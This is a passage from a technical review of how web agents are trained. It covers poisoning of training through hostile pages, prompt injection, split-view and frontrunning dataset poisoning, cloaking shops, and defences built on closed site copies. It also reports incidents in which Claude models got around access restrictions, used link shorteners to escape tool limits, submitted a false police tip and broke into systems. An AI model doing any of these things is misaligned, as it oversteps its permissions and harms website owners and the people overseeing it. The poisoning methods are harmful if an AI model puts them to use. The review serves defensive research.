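The copies worked mainly by keeping the original passage out of the search results. Agents followed eight copies in 70% to 85% of cases when they didn't retrieve the original, but in only 25% to 34% when they did, about as often as they followed a single copy. Search-R1 still followed the copies 55.5% of the time when it was forced to make at least three searches.

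Ordinary exact-match training on clean pages also taught agents to guess. When the researchers deleted the evidence, a 7B model declined to answer 47% of questions before this training and 3% to 14% after it.

The researchers then trained agents on deliberately altered collections in which they knew the right response:

- If they added copies of the original passage, or copies of a true or false claim, the right answer stayed the same.
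- If they edited the original passage to give a different answer, the new answer became the right one.
- If they deleted the evidence, the right response was to decline.

The true and false claims had the same wording apart from the answer, so neither the style nor the number of copies revealed which was true. The agent had to find the original passage. It first imitated about 3,600 successful searches by a 32B model that had received hints about which articles to look up. Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

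- **+1** for a correct answer after retrieving the original passage, or for declining when the evidence was missing
- **+0.25** for a correct answer without retrieving that passage
- **0** for declining a question that the collection could answer
- **−λ** for any other response, with λ set to 0.1

A separate bonus rewarded the agent for finding the relevant articles, whatever it then answered.

The penalty λ determines how confident the agent should be before it answers. Suppose it has retrieved the original passage and its answer has a probability p of being correct. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, and declining earns 0, so answering is better when

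p > λ/(1 + λ)

Under the ordinary reward, λ is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. With λ = 0.1, a guess is worth making only if its chance of being right is above about 9%. If the agent has not found the original passage, a correct answer earns only 0.25, and this threshold rises to λ/(0.25 + λ), or about 29%. It should be higher still, because the evidence may have been deleted, in which case declining earns 1.

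To preserve this threshold, the update subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the spread, because dividing would cancel out λ. When the researchers did divide by it, agents declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The exact-match agent comes from a separate run on the same questions as the EchoSpec agent. TrustRAG is a filter that removes clusters of similar passages from the search results.

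| Agent | Followed eight false copies | Correct despite eight false copies | Declined when evidence was deleted | Correct on seven ordinary question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 5.5% | 49.2% | 28.8% |
| Exact-match training | 67.7% | 8.1% | 1.4% | 36.5% |
| Untrained, with TrustRAG | 22.8% | 9.4% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 34.9% |
| EchoSpec, with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 19.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |

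Two other models trained this way followed eight copies in 30.4% and 30.6% of cases, so the full range is 29% to 31%. The filter alone lowered the rate further, but it often left the agent without the right passage.

Both the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning contributed to how often the agent followed the copies. It followed them in 47.2% of cases without reinforcement learning and in 69.4% without the demonstrations. Removing the penalty for wrong answers made almost no difference to that rate, but the agent then declined to answer only 20.6% of the time when the evidence was missing.

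The agent trained this way got slightly fewer ordinary questions right than one trained on exact matches, because it declined more often. It declined 27.8% of questions whose evidence was intact, so much of its caution is misplaced. It also partly learned to resist one model's writing style, since it followed 19.0% of false claims written by the model that wrote its training examples but 38.8% of those written by a different model.

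EchoSpec also teaches agents to accept the original source even after someone has edited it. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia that gets corrected, but a shop owner controls the original source for the shop's prices and stock, and could exploit this trust.

False pages from strangers could accidentally train an agent in the same way. In DeepResearcher, an agent that believes a false page gets no reward as long as the stored answer is correct, so it might learn to check further.

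### Is poisoning just prompt injection at an earlier date?

Boisvert and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiment. They answer that training made the student far more likely to follow the injected text, raising attack success in tau-Bench from 17% to 100%. But the objection is partly right, because the finished agent still has to read that text, so poisoning only made an existing prompt injection more reliable.

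Prompt injection doesn't explain cases in which the finished agent reads nothing hostile. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, models trained with the attacker's server later wrote insecure code in answers for which they never contacted it. A filter for injected text would have found nothing in those conversations.

The training itself doesn't have to involve an instruction either. An agent can learn to start free trials at the furniture shop because trials help it complete the task.

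### Why resistance to injection doesn't remove the training risk

Training can't reinforce an action the agent never takes, so attacks that begin with an instruction would fail against an agent that never obeyed text on web pages. Training an agent to resist injections before it visits live websites should therefore help, but current methods are only partly effective. Liu and colleagues' trained agent obeyed injections 21% of the time on VisualWebArena. At that rate, an agent would obey at least once in 85% of groups of eight attempts. Adding security instructions lowered the rate to 7%, at which an agent would still obey at least once in about 45% of groups.

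Even an agent that resisted every injected instruction would not be protected from a page that changes outcomes without giving instructions. At the furniture shop, the agent may try the membership for the same reason a person would, and the page can make that choice earn a higher reward without any text addressed to the agent.

Some attacks fall between injecting an instruction and breaking a filter. *PIPES* (2026) describes an attacker who changes one part of a tool's response to give the agent a false view of its environment and get it to order from the attacker's shop. EchoSpec's false claims also contain no commands, so an agent that ignores every injected instruction could still believe the claims.

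The studies by Liu, Mou, Wang and their colleagues counted cases in which agents leaked data or completed injected tasks, so they don't show how a hardened agent would respond to a page like the furniture shop's. The nearest evidence comes from Lai and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the attacker's advertising text but still learned to rely on the attacker's server.

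A trainer could penalise whole classes of actions, such as starting a subscription or entering payment details the task doesn't require. The trainer wouldn't need to recognise hostile text, and the penalty could outweigh the reward an agent gets from starting the free trial. Penalties would help much less against a shop that trains agents to prefer one brand of sofa, because choosing that brand is a legitimate action in any single rollout.

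## Closed copies of websites and how well training in them transfers

A trainer can keep strangers out of a training run by using closed copies of websites that the trainer controls. The four main ways to make them are running a website's software, replaying its recorded traffic, having a coding agent rebuild it, and putting millions of stored pages behind a private search engine. But an agent trained on copies may do worse on the real web.

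### Why developers leave the live web

Most developers who use closed copies want faster, more reliable training. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by OpenWebRL's trained 4B agent and found that 51 failed because of problems with access or the environment. Another 27 failed because the agent reasoned badly or lost track of the task's conditions, and 13 because it misread or mishandled the page. The other 9 failures resulted from the task's definition or the judge.

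Blocked pages can also make the agent learn the wrong thing during training. Suppose a site blocks one of five attempts at a task and the other four succeed. If the software doesn't detect the block, the blocked attempt gets an advantage of −2, and the update aims to make everything the agent did in that attempt less likely.

Live websites are also slow. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, an Apple project, cut the time from an action to the next screenshot from about 1.5 seconds to between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds by serving pages locally. The whole training run became 30% to 40% faster. For search agents, fees matter too. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, counted 73.2 million searches and page visits in one training run, which would have cost $59,000 to $243,000 at commercial prices. (Their own servers weren't free either, but the comparison leaves them out.)

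Finally, live pages change, so a researcher who repeats a run a month later can't tell whether a better score comes from a better method or from changes to the pages. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian et al., 2026), a later Apple project, lists delays, bot detection and poor reproducibility as the problems that closed copies remove.

None of these projects gives hostile content as a reason for isolation, so any protection against poisoning is a side effect. When Chae and colleagues call real websites unsafe, they mean that an agent might disturb other users or break a site's rules. Qu and colleagues want to shield training from random variation.

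### Self-hosted applications

WebArena's sites run working software, such as a shop, a forum and GitLab (a service for managing code), each with its own data. Ideally, the trainer starts a fresh copy of the site for every rollout. The agent can do whatever the software allows, such as placing an order or writing a post, and the site saves the result. The software produces each page on request, so the agent isn't limited to a recorded path. Links to other websites don't work if the trainer has blocked outside network access. At the end of the rollout, a program checks the agent's answer or the state of the site and sets the reward, and the trainer discards the copy.

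Fresh copies used to take a lot of computing resources, so some projects let many agents share one server, where one agent's changes could spoil another's task. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used containers that store only the parts of the disk that an agent changes. This cut the size of a copy of WebArena's shop from 6.8 gigabytes to 28 megabytes and its start time from 9 seconds to 1.8, and one machine could run more than 200 copies. In *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), rollouts share even the running software, and only the data that each rollout changes stays separate. This raised the number of rollouts per hour by up to 6.2 times.

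Lu and colleagues used their system to train Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. Its success rate on 110 WebArena tasks rose from about 25% to 57.3%, compared with 50.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had no such training. But the test also used self-hosted sites, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do on the live web. WebArena has only five websites, and adding another takes manual work.

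### Recorded traffic

Recording covers far more websites. Kar and colleagues automated it for a collection they call Weblica-Cache:

1. A 32B agent attempts a task on the live website while the software saves every request the browser sends and every response it gets.
2. The software replays the session. Some requests no longer match a saved one, because they contain a time or a session code that changes on every visit.
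3. By comparing the unmatched requests with the saved ones, the software works out which parts change and writes rules for that site to ignore them. It also makes up responses for requests that don't matter to the task, such as visitor statistics.
4. The software replays the session again with the network cut off. The recording enters the training set only if the agent completes the task.

This produced 15,600 tasks from a pool covering 146,000 websites. The agent sees the real site's design, text and pictures. Menus and other features that run in the browser can still work.

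The agent has trouble when it does something the recording doesn't cover. Suppose the recorded agent searched a furniture shop for "black leather sofa" and the agent in training searches for "three-seat sofa". The recording has no response to that request, so the software tries increasingly loose matches. These could return the results of a different search, and if nothing matches, the request fails. Actions that change something on the shop's server are also hard to reproduce, because the recording doesn't include the server.

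GPT-4o, which agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time, sets the reward after reading the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots. The website's text therefore still reaches both the agent and the judge, including anything hostile that was on the page when it was recorded.

### Websites rebuilt by coding agents

A coding agent can write a new website that behaves like a real one. The three projects here differ in how closely they follow an original.

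For Weblica-Synth, Kar and colleagues had Claude Code write new websites instead of copying particular ones. GPT-5.2 first analysed another model's attempts at the Online-Mind2Web tasks and listed 19,721 skills that they involved, such as opening a dropdown menu, which the researchers sorted into 144 groups. Claude Code then wrote each website for practising a given skill, with a random subject (from 1,160, such as banking or zoology) and a random visual style (from 961). Without these random choices, the sites looked much the same. Claude Code took screenshots of its work and corrected it until the site and its tasks worked.

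The training set has 2,560 such sites with 44,227 tasks. The sites have no server, but the browser can store the cart's contents for the length of a session. GPT-4o again provides the reward.

Chae and colleagues' system, VeriEnv, copies a real website, starting from screenshots. A coding agent writes the pages, the server software and a database, then opens the site in a browser and repairs what doesn't work. A language model invents tasks and writes a program for each one, which looks up the right answer in the database or checks what the agent being trained changed there. The reward comes from these programs instead of a judge. The process took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost an average of $3.60 per site. It failed for 39 of 136 websites, and the researchers trained on the other 97.

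Four graduate students tested samples of the results. Functions such as login, search and forms worked about 90% of the time, and 90% of the tasks could be completed. The automatic check was correct in only 76% of cases, mostly because resetting the database had changed the site's randomly generated data. According to Chae and colleagues, running the checking program again finds and fixes such errors.

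The system in *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses more than screenshots to copy a website. It records each page's structure, images and fonts, and how the page looks before and after each action. One agent builds the copy and another, which can't edit the code, compares it with this evidence. If the evidence shows that the copy is wrong, the builder repairs it. If the evidence is insufficient, the system returns to the real website for more. The second agent is useful because builders approve their own work too readily. Builders passed 219 of 229 versions, but the checking agent found faults in 39 of the 229.

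An agent in a rebuilt site can use any function that the coding agent wrote, in any order. Where a function is missing, it finds buttons that do nothing or links to missing pages, even if the site looks right. On five sites, copies from Xie and colleagues' WebAnything resembled the originals more closely than those from WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents rebuild sites together. But the WebHarbor copies passed 23 of 30 functional tests, while the WebAnything copies passed 19.

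### A local search engine over stored pages

Agents that answer research questions search and read but rarely need to change anything on a website, so a large collection of stored pages can replace the web for them. Qu and colleagues built one for LiteResearcher, starting with Wikipedia and BBC News articles. A language model wrote questions and answers from each article. The researchers then deleted the article from the collection so the agent would have to find the answer elsewhere. For every question that passed a quality check, they searched the live web and added the related pages they found.

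The collection grew to about 32 million pages from more than a million domains. A local search engine answers a query in about 0.15 seconds, and a database returns a page's text in 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds for a commercial page reader.

The agent can search for anything. If the collection doesn't cover what it searches for, the search engine returns the closest pages it has, and the agent can't open a page that isn't stored. The reward depends on whether the agent answers the question correctly.

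Before each stage of training, the model tries every question eight times, and the researchers keep only those it answers correctly between one and seven times, as with OpenWebRL's mixed groups. Questions it gets right all eight times or not at all would have no effect on the update.

### How the agents score on the live web

Agents trained on closed copies get better at using real websites. The scores below come from tests on live sites or, for LiteResearcher, with live search tools.

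| Agent | Training in closed copies | Live test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weblica-8B | Reinforcement learning on generated sites | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Weblica-8B | Same | DeepShop | 24.1% | 34.2% |
| Weblica-8B | Same | WebTailBench | 21.8% | 33.5% |
| VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B | Imitation of its successful attempts on 97 rebuilt sites | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 13.2% | 20.5% |
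| VeriEnv, Llama-3.2-3B | Same | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| LiteResearcher-4B | Reinforcement learning on 32 million stored pages | GAIA, text questions | 55.6% | 71.3% |

LiteResearcher's "before" score was measured after training on demonstrations, so the 15.7-point gain comes from reinforcement learning alone. For Weblica-8B, the "before" score is that of the untrained model, so the gain also includes the effect of 51,700 demonstrations. Kar and colleagues found that demonstrations and reinforcement learning together worked better than either alone. The demonstrations apparently came from live websites, since some of the recorded attempts failed because of timeouts or because the site had changed, so Weblica-8B did not learn entirely from closed copies.

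Training on the generated sites also covers skills taken from Online-Mind2Web, which could inflate Weblica-8B's score on that test. The effect is probably small, because the model gained about as much on the other two tests.

Weblica-8B's advantage over other open models depends on how many attempts it gets. With one attempt of up to 30 steps, it averages 35.6% on the three tests. MolmoWeb-8B, which learned by imitating a very large set of recordings, averages 42.4% with at least 100 steps. Weblica-8B's average rises to 47.6% when it gets two attempts and a task counts as solved if either succeeds. Gao and colleagues later used the same closed copies to train a single 8B model for phones, desktop computers and websites. It scored 39.1% on Online-Mind2Web, about the same as Weblica-8B.

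The VeriEnv agents are much weaker. Their scores are not comparable with Weblica-8B's because Chae and colleagues left out 80 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, where the websites blocked agents. VeriEnv uses the database checks only to choose which attempts the model imitates, and leaves full reinforcement learning to future work.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate 5,856 recordings from their rebuilt sites. Its success rate rose from 24.2% to 34.1% on REAL and from 16.4% to 29.7% on WebArena-Verified, but both benchmarks also use closed copies. On Odysseys-Easy, the model fully completed four of 44 tasks after training, up from two, which is too few to show much about transfer.

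### Why the live-trained scores are hard to compare

OpenWebRL's 8B agent, which trained on live websites, scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, 28 points more than Weblica-8B with the same limit of 30 steps. This lead is not a fair measure of what live training adds, because the two projects differed in other ways. OpenWebRL started from a version of the model that reasons at length before acting, which solved 38.7% of the tasks before training, compared with 28.6% for Weblica's starting model. On DeepShop the starting models were 20 points apart. OpenWebRL's demonstrations came from a 235B model and Weblica's from a 32B one. OpenWebRL also used its own software to run the agent, and its official scores come from runs on a commercial browser service that solves the puzzles websites use to block bots.

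AgentCPM-Explore is a closer counterpart to LiteResearcher. It is also a 4B research agent, but it trained on the live internet. Qu and colleagues report that LiteResearcher scored higher on all eight benchmarks they used, including 71.3% against 63.9% on GAIA. On BrowseComp, it scored 27.5% against 24.1%, but only with a technique that summarises earlier steps to save space. Without that technique, LiteResearcher scored 20.3%.

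Reinforcement learning added only 3.8 points to AgentCPM-Explore's GAIA score, and its developers blame the unstable live environment for much of the noise in its rewards. This supports the engineering case for closed copies, but AgentCPM-Explore and LiteResearcher also used different training methods. AgentCPM-Explore, the agent trained live, had slightly less room to improve because it started reinforcement learning at about 60% on GAIA, while LiteResearcher started at 55.6%.

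### The case for training on the live web

Zheng and colleagues, who built DeepResearcher, argue that training on a fixed collection of documents teaches an agent to expect that the answer is always there. On the real web, information may be missing, out of date or spread over several sites, and the quality of search results varies. They found that the agent they trained on the live web made plans, checked answers against a second source and sometimes admitted that it had found no answer. Live training also took engineering effort, including a cluster of 50 servers to handle thousands of simultaneous searches and page requests.

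The main evidence is a comparison with Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two agents trained by reinforcement learning on local text collections. The table shows the better result of the two on each question set. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Question set | DeepResearcher | Best locally trained agent | That agent searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 61.9% | 60.0% | Local Wikipedia |
| TriviaQA | 85.0% | 79.1% | Web |
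| HotpotQA | 64.3% | 63.0% | Local Wikipedia |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.6% | 65.8% | Web |
| MuSiQue | 29.3% | 28.3% | Local Wikipedia |
| Bamboogle | 72.8% | 65.6% | Web |
| PopQA | 52.7% | 47.0% | Local Wikipedia |

DeepResearcher leads on all seven test sets, but by less than two points on four of them. When scored by word overlap with the reference answer, which was the basis for its reward in training, it falls behind Search-R1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Its often-quoted lead of 7.2 points comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so the lead amounts to nine more correct answers and could be due to chance.

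Bamboogle matters here because some of its questions need information from outside Wikipedia. R1-Searcher had access to a web search engine in this test and still did worse than DeepResearcher, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence for live training. But by their description, R1-Searcher restricts each query to Wikipedia and always summarises the first three results, while DeepResearcher can search anywhere and choose what to open. The agents also differ in their training questions and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the live web.

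It also can't separate the effect of the live web changing from the effect of it being much larger than Wikipedia. LiteResearcher's results suggest that size is a large part of the advantage. Its collection doesn't change during training but covers more than a million domains, and what the agent learned there carried over to live search. As training went on, the agent read more pages per question and sent more queries at once, both in the closed collection and on GAIA. An agent that has to notice when a page is out of date might still need to train on the real web, or on a copy in which the trainer changes pages.

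### How much of the realism gap has been measured

The sim-to-real gap is the loss in performance from training on an imitation instead of the real thing. Kar and colleagues' results for Weblica-8B allow an estimate of part of it. They also tested the model on 250 generated websites that it had not seen in training, where it solved 70.6% of tasks, compared with an average of 35.6% on the live tests. The untrained model scored 56.9% and 24.8%, so most of that difference comes from the difficulty of the tasks. Training added 13.7 points on generated sites and 10.8 on live ones, so most of the improvement carried over. The comparison is rough because a point may be harder to gain on one test than on another.

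Kar and colleagues also compared training on recorded websites with training on generated ones, testing both on the live web. The agent trained on recordings scored 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web and 30.2% on WebTailBench, several points below the agent trained on generated sites. On DeepShop it did slightly better, with 35.8% against 34.2%. Exact resemblance to a real website therefore seems to matter less than one might expect. An agent may learn more from an invented shop where it can try anything than from an exact copy of a real shop that works along only one path. Mixing the two kinds did not help in early attempts.

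No one has measured how much better or worse the same agent would be if it had trained on the live web. Chae and colleagues write that the gap between simulated and real environments is much smaller for websites than for robots, as long as the copy reproduces the site's functions faithfully, but they don't test this directly. They did find that VeriEnv improved agents more than PAE, a method designed for training on real websites, but the experiment used WebArena's self-hosted sites in place of real ones, and the two methods also differed in their tasks and rewards. Yan and colleagues argue, by contrast, that simulated environments leave a persistent gap because they miss real software's hidden state and side effects, but they don't measure this gap on live websites either.

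Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B once in ordinary containers and once in their own system, with the same starting model, reward, number of rollouts and final test. The two agents scored 12.9% and 13.1% on WebArena, so sharing the software did no measurable harm. A similarly controlled comparison of training on live websites and on copies of the same sites would measure what an agent loses by training in isolation.

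## What closed copies leave open, and mixed arrangements

A closed copy of a real website contains whatever the site sent to the software that recorded it. Outsiders can't change the copy afterwards, but any malicious content the site sent during the recording stays in it. An attacker who can't reach the training run can therefore target the recording instead.

How exposed a closed copy is to poisoning depends on how it was made. Recordings such as Weblica-Cache keep the original site's text, pictures and scripts. VeriEnv rebuilds sites from screenshots, which leaves out hidden text, but the coding agent may reproduce a visible trick, such as a sorting menu that works only after the visitor starts a free trial. LiteResearcher's collection of 32 million pages includes some that its developers found by searching the live web, so it could contain a poisoned page that ranked well when they searched.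 Websites that a coding agent invents, like those in Weblica-Synth, are the least exposed because no outside site supplies the pages.

### Two attacks on datasets collected from the web

Attacks at the moment of capture are older than web agents. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two such attacks on datasets for training image and language models.

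Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, with a caption for each picture. Storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the publishers from distributing the pictures, so each user downloads them from the original sites, sometimes years later. In *split-view poisoning*, the attacker changes what an address returns after the publisher has listed it. The easiest way is to buy expired domain names on the list. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because the altered picture stays up as long as the attacker keeps the domain name.

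At 2023 prices, anyone could buy control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 40,000) for $60 a year, and the same share of COYO-700M for the same price. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, anyone could buy control of 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken almost a year and some domain names had expired in the meantime.

The researchers bought six expired domain names from each of ten datasets and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found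 none.

*Frontrunning poisoning* suits an attacker who can change a page only briefly. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers often train language models on complete copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The copying software goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could insert a false statement shortly before then, and it would remain in the published copy even if editors removed it from the site an hour later.

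The researchers used past edits and the time editors took to undo them to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. In other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Anyone editing that many articles would run into Wikipedia's limits and bans, so these figures are better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit survives.

### The same attacks on task lists and recordings

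A list of web-agent tasks resembles a dataset of captioned images, with instructions in place of captions. Someone who buys an expired domain on WebGym's list can't change the instructions, but they can choose a domain whose tasks suit their purpose, just as Carlini and colleagues chose images by their captions. In live-web training, the buyer then controls the page for the whole run.

If the trainer makes a closed copy, the buyer needs to own the name only during the recording. Kar and colleagues recorded tasks from an earlier list, so some names could have changed hands between the listing and the recording. Publishing the recordings protects later users from further changes, but if a project publishes only the list and the recording software, every team that makes its own recordings faces the same risk again.

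Frontrunning would suit someone who posts a false review that moderators will soon delete. Such a review has little effect on live-web training. If a run lasts ten days and the review stays up for an hour, it appears in about one of the 245 rollouts that a small site might receive. But if a recorder copies the page during that hour, the review can appear in every attempt at a task that uses the copy.

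The reviewer has to guess when the recorder will come, because trainers don't announce this as Wikipedia does. But if the recorder works through a public list in order, its visits can be predicted. Carlini and colleagues observed people downloading one dataset, and most went through it from the first address to the last. The owner of a site near the top of a task list could notice the recorder and estimate when it would reach a page further down. Recording the sites in random order would prevent this. A shop's owner doesn't need good timing, since their server can detect an automated visitor and serve it the altered page whenever it arrives.

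The way Kar and colleagues selected their recordings could even help an attacker, because they kept only those in which the agent completed the task. At the furniture shop, an agent that ignores the free trial usually fails, so the researchers would discard its recording, while an agent that starts the trial succeeds and its recording enters the training set. That recording may contain no responses for any other path through the shop. During training, attempts without the trial would then fail even more often than on the live site, and the update would reinforce starting trials more strongly. (This follows from how the selection works. Kar and colleagues did not look for such cases.)

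### What a trainer can do with a fixed copy

A fixed copy gives the trainer four advantages over a live page.

They can *inspect* it before training, for example by searching all the pages for text addressed to AI agents or for links to unrelated servers. Automatic screening is unreliable, since the best guardrail that Boisvert and colleagues tested missed about 30% of their poisoned web samples. It would probably also miss the furniture shop, because none of its text is hostile. But the trainer can take as long as they like, and the shop can't swap in a clean page during the inspection.

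Trainers can *hash* the content. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing hashes with image datasets, and six of the ten datasets now do so. But hashes work badly for content that stays on other people's servers. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the other pictures still online had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, and a strict check would discard them all. A shop's homepage, which can show different products at every visit, would almost never match. Trainers who store their own copies of the pages avoid this problem. They can use the hash to confirm that the pages in the run are the ones someone inspected, though not that the pages are harmless.

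With a closed copy, trainers can rerun the training. If an agent has learned to start free trials, they can retrain it without the suspect shop and see whether the habit disappears. If one of 100 suspect sites is responsible, halving the remaining suspects with each run would identify it in about seven runs, provided that the results don't vary much by chance. On the live web, the page may have changed or disappeared before the training can be rerun.

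They can also *withdraw* it, which removes the page from future runs. If the trainer kept records, it is possible to identify which existing models learned from the page, but those models keep what they learned.

However, a copy preserves a poisoned page until someone finds it. On the live web, moderators delete false reviews, owners regain control of hacked shops and attackers lose interest. A recording keeps serving the same page in every run, and other developers who download the collection train on it too. But the attacker can no longer adjust the page as the agent improves.

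Any one page makes up a small share of a large collection. Kar and colleagues trained on 10,000 recorded tasks and 10,000 generated ones, so each recording was 0.005% of the total. An attacker's pages would need to appear in about 90 tasks to match the share that a site with ten tasks has in OpenWebRL.

### Copies go out of date

An agent trained on last year's copy of a shopping site may have trouble when the site moves its search box. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measures this effect with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions modelled on different periods of web design. The content and tasks are the same in all six, so any difference in scores must come from the design. Older versions lack conveniences such as a table of contents. The fifth represents current commercial websites, with pop-up advertisements and icons in place of labels. The sixth is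 minimal for two of the sites.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate recordings of a stronger agent's successful attempts, using the text version of each page. None of the training in the table included the sixth version.

| Versions used in training | Success on version 1 (oldest) | Success on version 5 (current) | Success on version 6 (never in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
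| Version 1 | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training only on the oldest version cut the agent's success on the current design to about half, compared with no training. The agent did worse the more a design differed from the one it had learned, scoring 19.1%, 16.5% and 15.2% on the versions in between. Training on five versions raised its success on all six, including the one left out of training.

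Part of that last gain is probably due to more data. There were about 126 recordings per version, so the agent that learned from five versions had about five times as many as an agent that learned from one, and Ishmam and Marino found that scores rose steadily with the number of recordings. The experiment also exaggerates how quickly copies go out of date, because its versions represent decades of design, whereas a trainer's copy might be a few months old. The agents learned by imitation, and agents that explore a site through reinforcement learning may adapt better. Agents that rely on screenshots, however, may cope worse with design changes. An untrained 8B model's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the six versions when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels, but only from 19.4% to 27.5% when it worked from a text version of each page.

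The obvious remedy is to make new copies regularly and keep using the old ones alongside them. But each new copy gives attackers another chance to have malicious content in place when a site is copied. Reusing an old list of addresses is especially risky because more of the domain names have lapsed. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that lapsed domains accounted for 6.5% of the images in a dataset from 2010, compared with 0.3% in one published in 2022.

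### Harm that agents do to websites

Live access also puts the websites at risk. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude models had taken on real systems:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that the model should not have submitted
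- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of the tool that fetched web pages for it

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified the agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

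Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's account, reports that access will stay off until the company has checked its security and monitoring, and that Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures.

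The incidents all happened in evaluations and internal use, and in them the models harmed others. Anthropic did not report that any website had poisoned a model, and the suspension is not a defence against poisoning. The incidents still matter to the choice between live sites and copies, because an agent training on the live web can do the same things and makes many more attempts. If it completes the task by getting around a restriction, a judge that checks only the result rewards the workaround. Each attempt that starts a trial at the furniture shop also leaves the shop with a fake customer.

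A closed copy keeps outside pages out of training only if it is actually cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for more cases. A filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A similar mistake in a training run could let outside pages in without the trainer noticing. The search looked for damage to other people's systems, not for pages that had influenced a model.

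Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it executes and alerts a person. A trainer could also use such a check to protect a closed run against poisoning.

### Mixed arrangements and a shop that cloaks

A trainer can choose from six arrangements that fall between unlimited access to the live web and no access. Developers have used parts of several of them, mostly to make training more reliable, but no published study found as of early December 2026 tests any of them against poisoning.

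| Arrangement | What developers have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved site list | OpenWebRL removed obscure and unstable sites | Choosing sites for security |
| Read-only access through a recording proxy | Kar and colleagues recorded and replayed traffic | Blocking actions that change a live site |
| Closed training, then a short live phase | OpAgent mixed live and self-hosted sites | Limiting live training to a short final phase |
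| Live evaluation only | Weblica and LiteResearcher, which did well on live tests | Using it as a defence |
| Cap on each domain's share of updates | OpenWebRL capped tasks per site in its demonstrations, for variety | A cap during reinforcement learning |
| Fetching each page from several places | Chen and colleagues compared pages under different browser names | Doing this during training |

To compare them, suppose the furniture shop shows people a normal results page but shows automated visitors the page where sorting requires a free trial.

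An *approved site list* keeps out pages that strangers set up for the purpose and, if someone rechecks the list before each run, domain names that have changed hands. The furniture shop would probably get onto the list, because it is a real business and a reviewer sees the normal page. The list also admits everything that other people put on an approved site, including reviews and advertisements. The software has to check where each request ends up, since Claude's use of link shorteners shows that an agent may find a way around a simple restriction.

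A *recording proxy* sits between the agent and the web and saves every page. A read-only version also blocks requests that would change something on the site, such as form submissions. It would stop the agent from starting a trial at the furniture shop. If the agent can find the right sofa only by sorting, every attempt then fails and the software discards the group, so the agent learns nothing from the shop. The read-only proxy would also have stopped the false police tip, assuming the form worked in the usual way. But read-only access rules out many useful tasks, including filling a cart on most shops, and a page can still teach the agent to prefer a brand, because the agent only has to read it. The proxy helps against cloaking mainly because the trainer keeps the page the shop showed the agent.

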